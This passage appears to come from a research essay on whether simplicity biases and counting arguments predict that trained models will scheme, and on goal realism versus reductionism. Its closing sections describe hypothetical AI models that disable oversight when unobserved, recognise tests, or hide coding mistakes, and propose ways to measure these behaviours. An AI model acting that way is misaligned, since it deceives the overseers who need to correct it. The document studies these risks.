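Experiments measure the complexity of a table of outputs, which can be quite different from the complexity of a goal. For example, in one game, two players take turns removing stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A perfect player is offered the first move on heaps of different sizes and accepts whenever it can force a win.

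If each turn removes one, two or three stones, the player declines when the number of stones is a multiple of four, so its table of answers repeats every four rows. If each turn must remove a square number of stones (1, 4, 9 and so on), the player declines at 2, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20 and 22, and then not again until 34. The goal is the same in both games, but the second table is much less regular. If the goal is reversed under the first rule, so that whoever takes the last stone loses, the table only shifts by one row. A compression program such as Lempel-Ziv would therefore give very similar scores to opposite goals under the first rule, and quite different scores to the same goal under the two rules.

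True Kolmogorov complexity is more closely tied to the goal. A program can contain the goal, the rules and an instruction to search through every possible line of play, so

K(table) ≤ K(goal) + K(rules) + K(search) + constant

A simple goal in a world with simple rules therefore always has a table with a short description. For chess, however, the search would take far too long for a network with a fixed number of layers to run. The network would have to learn approximations, which may take up many weights. A bias towards tables that are simple for a network to represent could then favour a fixed habit, such as running to the right, over skilled pursuit of a simple goal.

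### Changing the description language

Changing the description language can also reverse which of two goals is simpler. Carlsmith observes that "hydrogen" probably doesn't strike people as a simple concept, whereas "threat" does, because threats mattered so much in human evolution. In a language based on physics, "hydrogen" would be the simpler concept. With invented description lengths, the comparison might look like this.

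| | Language based on physics | Language based on everyday life |
|---|---|---|
| "Make more hydrogen" | 10 bits | 25 bits |
| "Reduce threats" | 40 bits | 5 bits |
| Odds at slope 1 | 10^9 to 1 for hydrogen | 10^6 to 1 for reducing threats |

The code lengths that two general-purpose languages assign can differ by up to a constant. Here a constant of 35 bits would be enough to allow the reversal, and the real one would almost certainly be larger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could even design a language in which the correct planner and reward function have the code "0" and all the alternatives have extremely long codes. They describe the question of what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem.

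Carlsmith calls the view that simplicity is objective, and that different measures all track it imperfectly, "simplicity realism". He does not want to assume this view, though it may have some merit. Several measures agree on small Boolean functions, which supports it, but nobody has made a similar comparison for goals. For a pretrained model, the most relevant language for measuring simplicity is presumably the network's own way of representing concepts. The network learned its concepts from human text, so it may well represent threats more readily than a physicist's language would.

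### No true goals to find

A preference for simplicity helps a network predict the world, but there are no true goals for it to help the network find. A model that has learned to collect gold coins might value coins, gold or shiny things, and no measurement shows which it ought to value. Carlsmith makes an exception for some forms of moral realism, which hold that there are moral facts to discover. Otherwise, a preference for simple goals would resemble that of a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but still likes a simple morality, out of a habit formed in subjects where simple theories tend to be true.

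Such a bias could still affect the result. Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers relied on colour when shape would have worked equally well, although neither was the correct cue. But if the same bias influences goals, neural networks' success at prediction is not evidence of how strong that influence is. There is also no reason to expect the bias to favour the intended goal, since it would favour whichever goal the network happens to represent most easily.

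A simplicity bias may help a model learn facts in the ordinary way, including what the developers want and what the grader rewards. But intended-goal models, reward-seekers and schemers can all use accurate knowledge of these facts, so the bias could make all three better informed without making any of them more likely.

### Are goals real?

All of this assumes that a trained model has a goal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* distinguishes two views of goals. According to "goal realism", a goal is something inside the system that explains its behaviour. According to "goal reductionism", a model learns many habits that different contexts activate, and saying it has a goal is a way of summarising what it does.

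The counting argument is affected by whether probability is spread over goals or over behaviours. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain other variables. If goals explain behaviour, his rule would allow an even spread of probability over goals but not over behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, and they also argue that goals are not fundamental in this way.

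Belrose and Pope base their case partly on an argument they quote from Beren Millidge, about a design that some writers on scheming imagine: a general engine for achieving goals, with a separate slot that holds the goal. Millidge argues that this design is inefficient because the system has to keep information that matters only for goals it doesn't have, and it can't take shortcuts suited to the goal it does have. Training usually works better when the whole network adapts to the task.

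Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's internal objective may be a poor guide to what it does. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for N plans for an operation, and a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is 1, it does whatever the language model suggests. If N is 100, it picks a cautious plan, and a plan that the language model would produce once in a million tries has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the 100. If N is enormous, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope do not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, because such a plan would not best match the features the classifier has learned to associate with safety.

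The example shows that an objective alone does not determine behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against realism than Belrose and Pope suggest. Someone who knew about the classifier could predict that a more thorough search would lead to strange plans, while someone who had seen only the sensible plans at N = 100 would have little reason to expect them.

Their other main example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where most black dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same number of flies, so natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied that Fodor wrongly assumed the frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content. In Belrose and Pope's version of this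 reply, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise inner goal, and SGD has the same task with neural networks.

Belrose and Pope list Daniel Dennett among the philosophers sympathetic to reductionism. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. On this view, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having that goal, so it can have a goal without a part that stores it.

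Realists reply that two motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. If someone moves the frog to a pond full of floating black seeds, it matters a great deal whether it snaps at flies or at dots. An AI model may face a similar change when it leaves training and gains access to money, other computers or the training of its successors. Situations that were unlikely during training may then become common.

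Reductionists can accept this. Belrose and Pope themselves say that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. A schemer and an intended-goal model meet that condition because they behave differently when a real opportunity arises. Reductionists can therefore still distinguish the two, but the question becomes one about outputs on inputs that training did not include. Belrose and Pope hope to answer such questions by studying the behaviour that the training data illustrate, but they acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

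The two views give different meanings to a prior over goals. Suppose the same kind of training produces 100 maze agents. In new mazes, 60 always go to the coin, 25 always go right, and 15 do one or the other depending on the maze. For a reductionist, the probability of a coin-seeking agent is about 60%, or up to about 75% if it seems useful to describe some or all of the last 15 that way. A realist could say that only 40 of the 60 are aiming at coins, while the other 20 are aiming at round things and have only met round things that are coins. To find out, researchers would have to add other round objects to the mazes or identify the part of the network that represents the target.

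For a reductionist, the function prior is the right kind of object, but how to group functions when adding up their probabilities is partly a matter of convention. For a realist, the groups reflect facts about mechanisms, which a table of outputs may not reveal. Which view is more useful may depend on the model. If one internal part predicts what a model does across many new situations, it makes sense to ask how often training produces that part, but if the model is a loose collection of habits, there may be nothing else to find.

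### Questions that need no goals

Some predictions avoid the problem of sorting functions by goal. If someone specifies a new input x and two possible outputs, A and B, the function prior gives the odds directly:

odds of A against B on x = P(fits S and gives A on x) ÷ P(fits S and gives B on x)

Here S is the training set, as before. After training on the four rows in which the first input is 0, the three-weight network is equally likely to output 0 or 1 when only the first input is on. If the second input is on as well, 0 is three times as likely as 1. We can calculate these odds without assuming anything about what the network is trying to do. For larger models, developers can estimate such odds by repeating the training run. They might write 200 new prompts in which a coding model can either report a mistake or hide it, then record what fraction of runs produce a model that hides more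 than a few mistakes.

An observer can also predict some effects of changed incentives without knowing which goal an agent has. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some "what if" questions have the same answer for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. For example, if pressing the left button carries an extra penalty of 0.5, both of the agents with the buttons still press it, and if the extra penalty is 2, both switch to the right button. As long as the wiring stays the same, an observer who knows that they value going left at 1 more than going right can predict this without knowing whether they care about the button or the room.

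Researchers could also replace the names of motivations with patterns of behaviour in specified situations. One situation might offer high reward for open misbehaviour, and another might offer a chance to disable oversight without being seen.

| Misbehaves openly for reward | Disables oversight when unobserved | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Intended-goal model |
| Yes | No | Reward-seeker |
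| No | Yes | Schemer |
| Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The probabilities of these four patterns are well defined and add up to 1, even if the interpretations are wrong. The first row also includes any schemer that recognises the second situation as a test.
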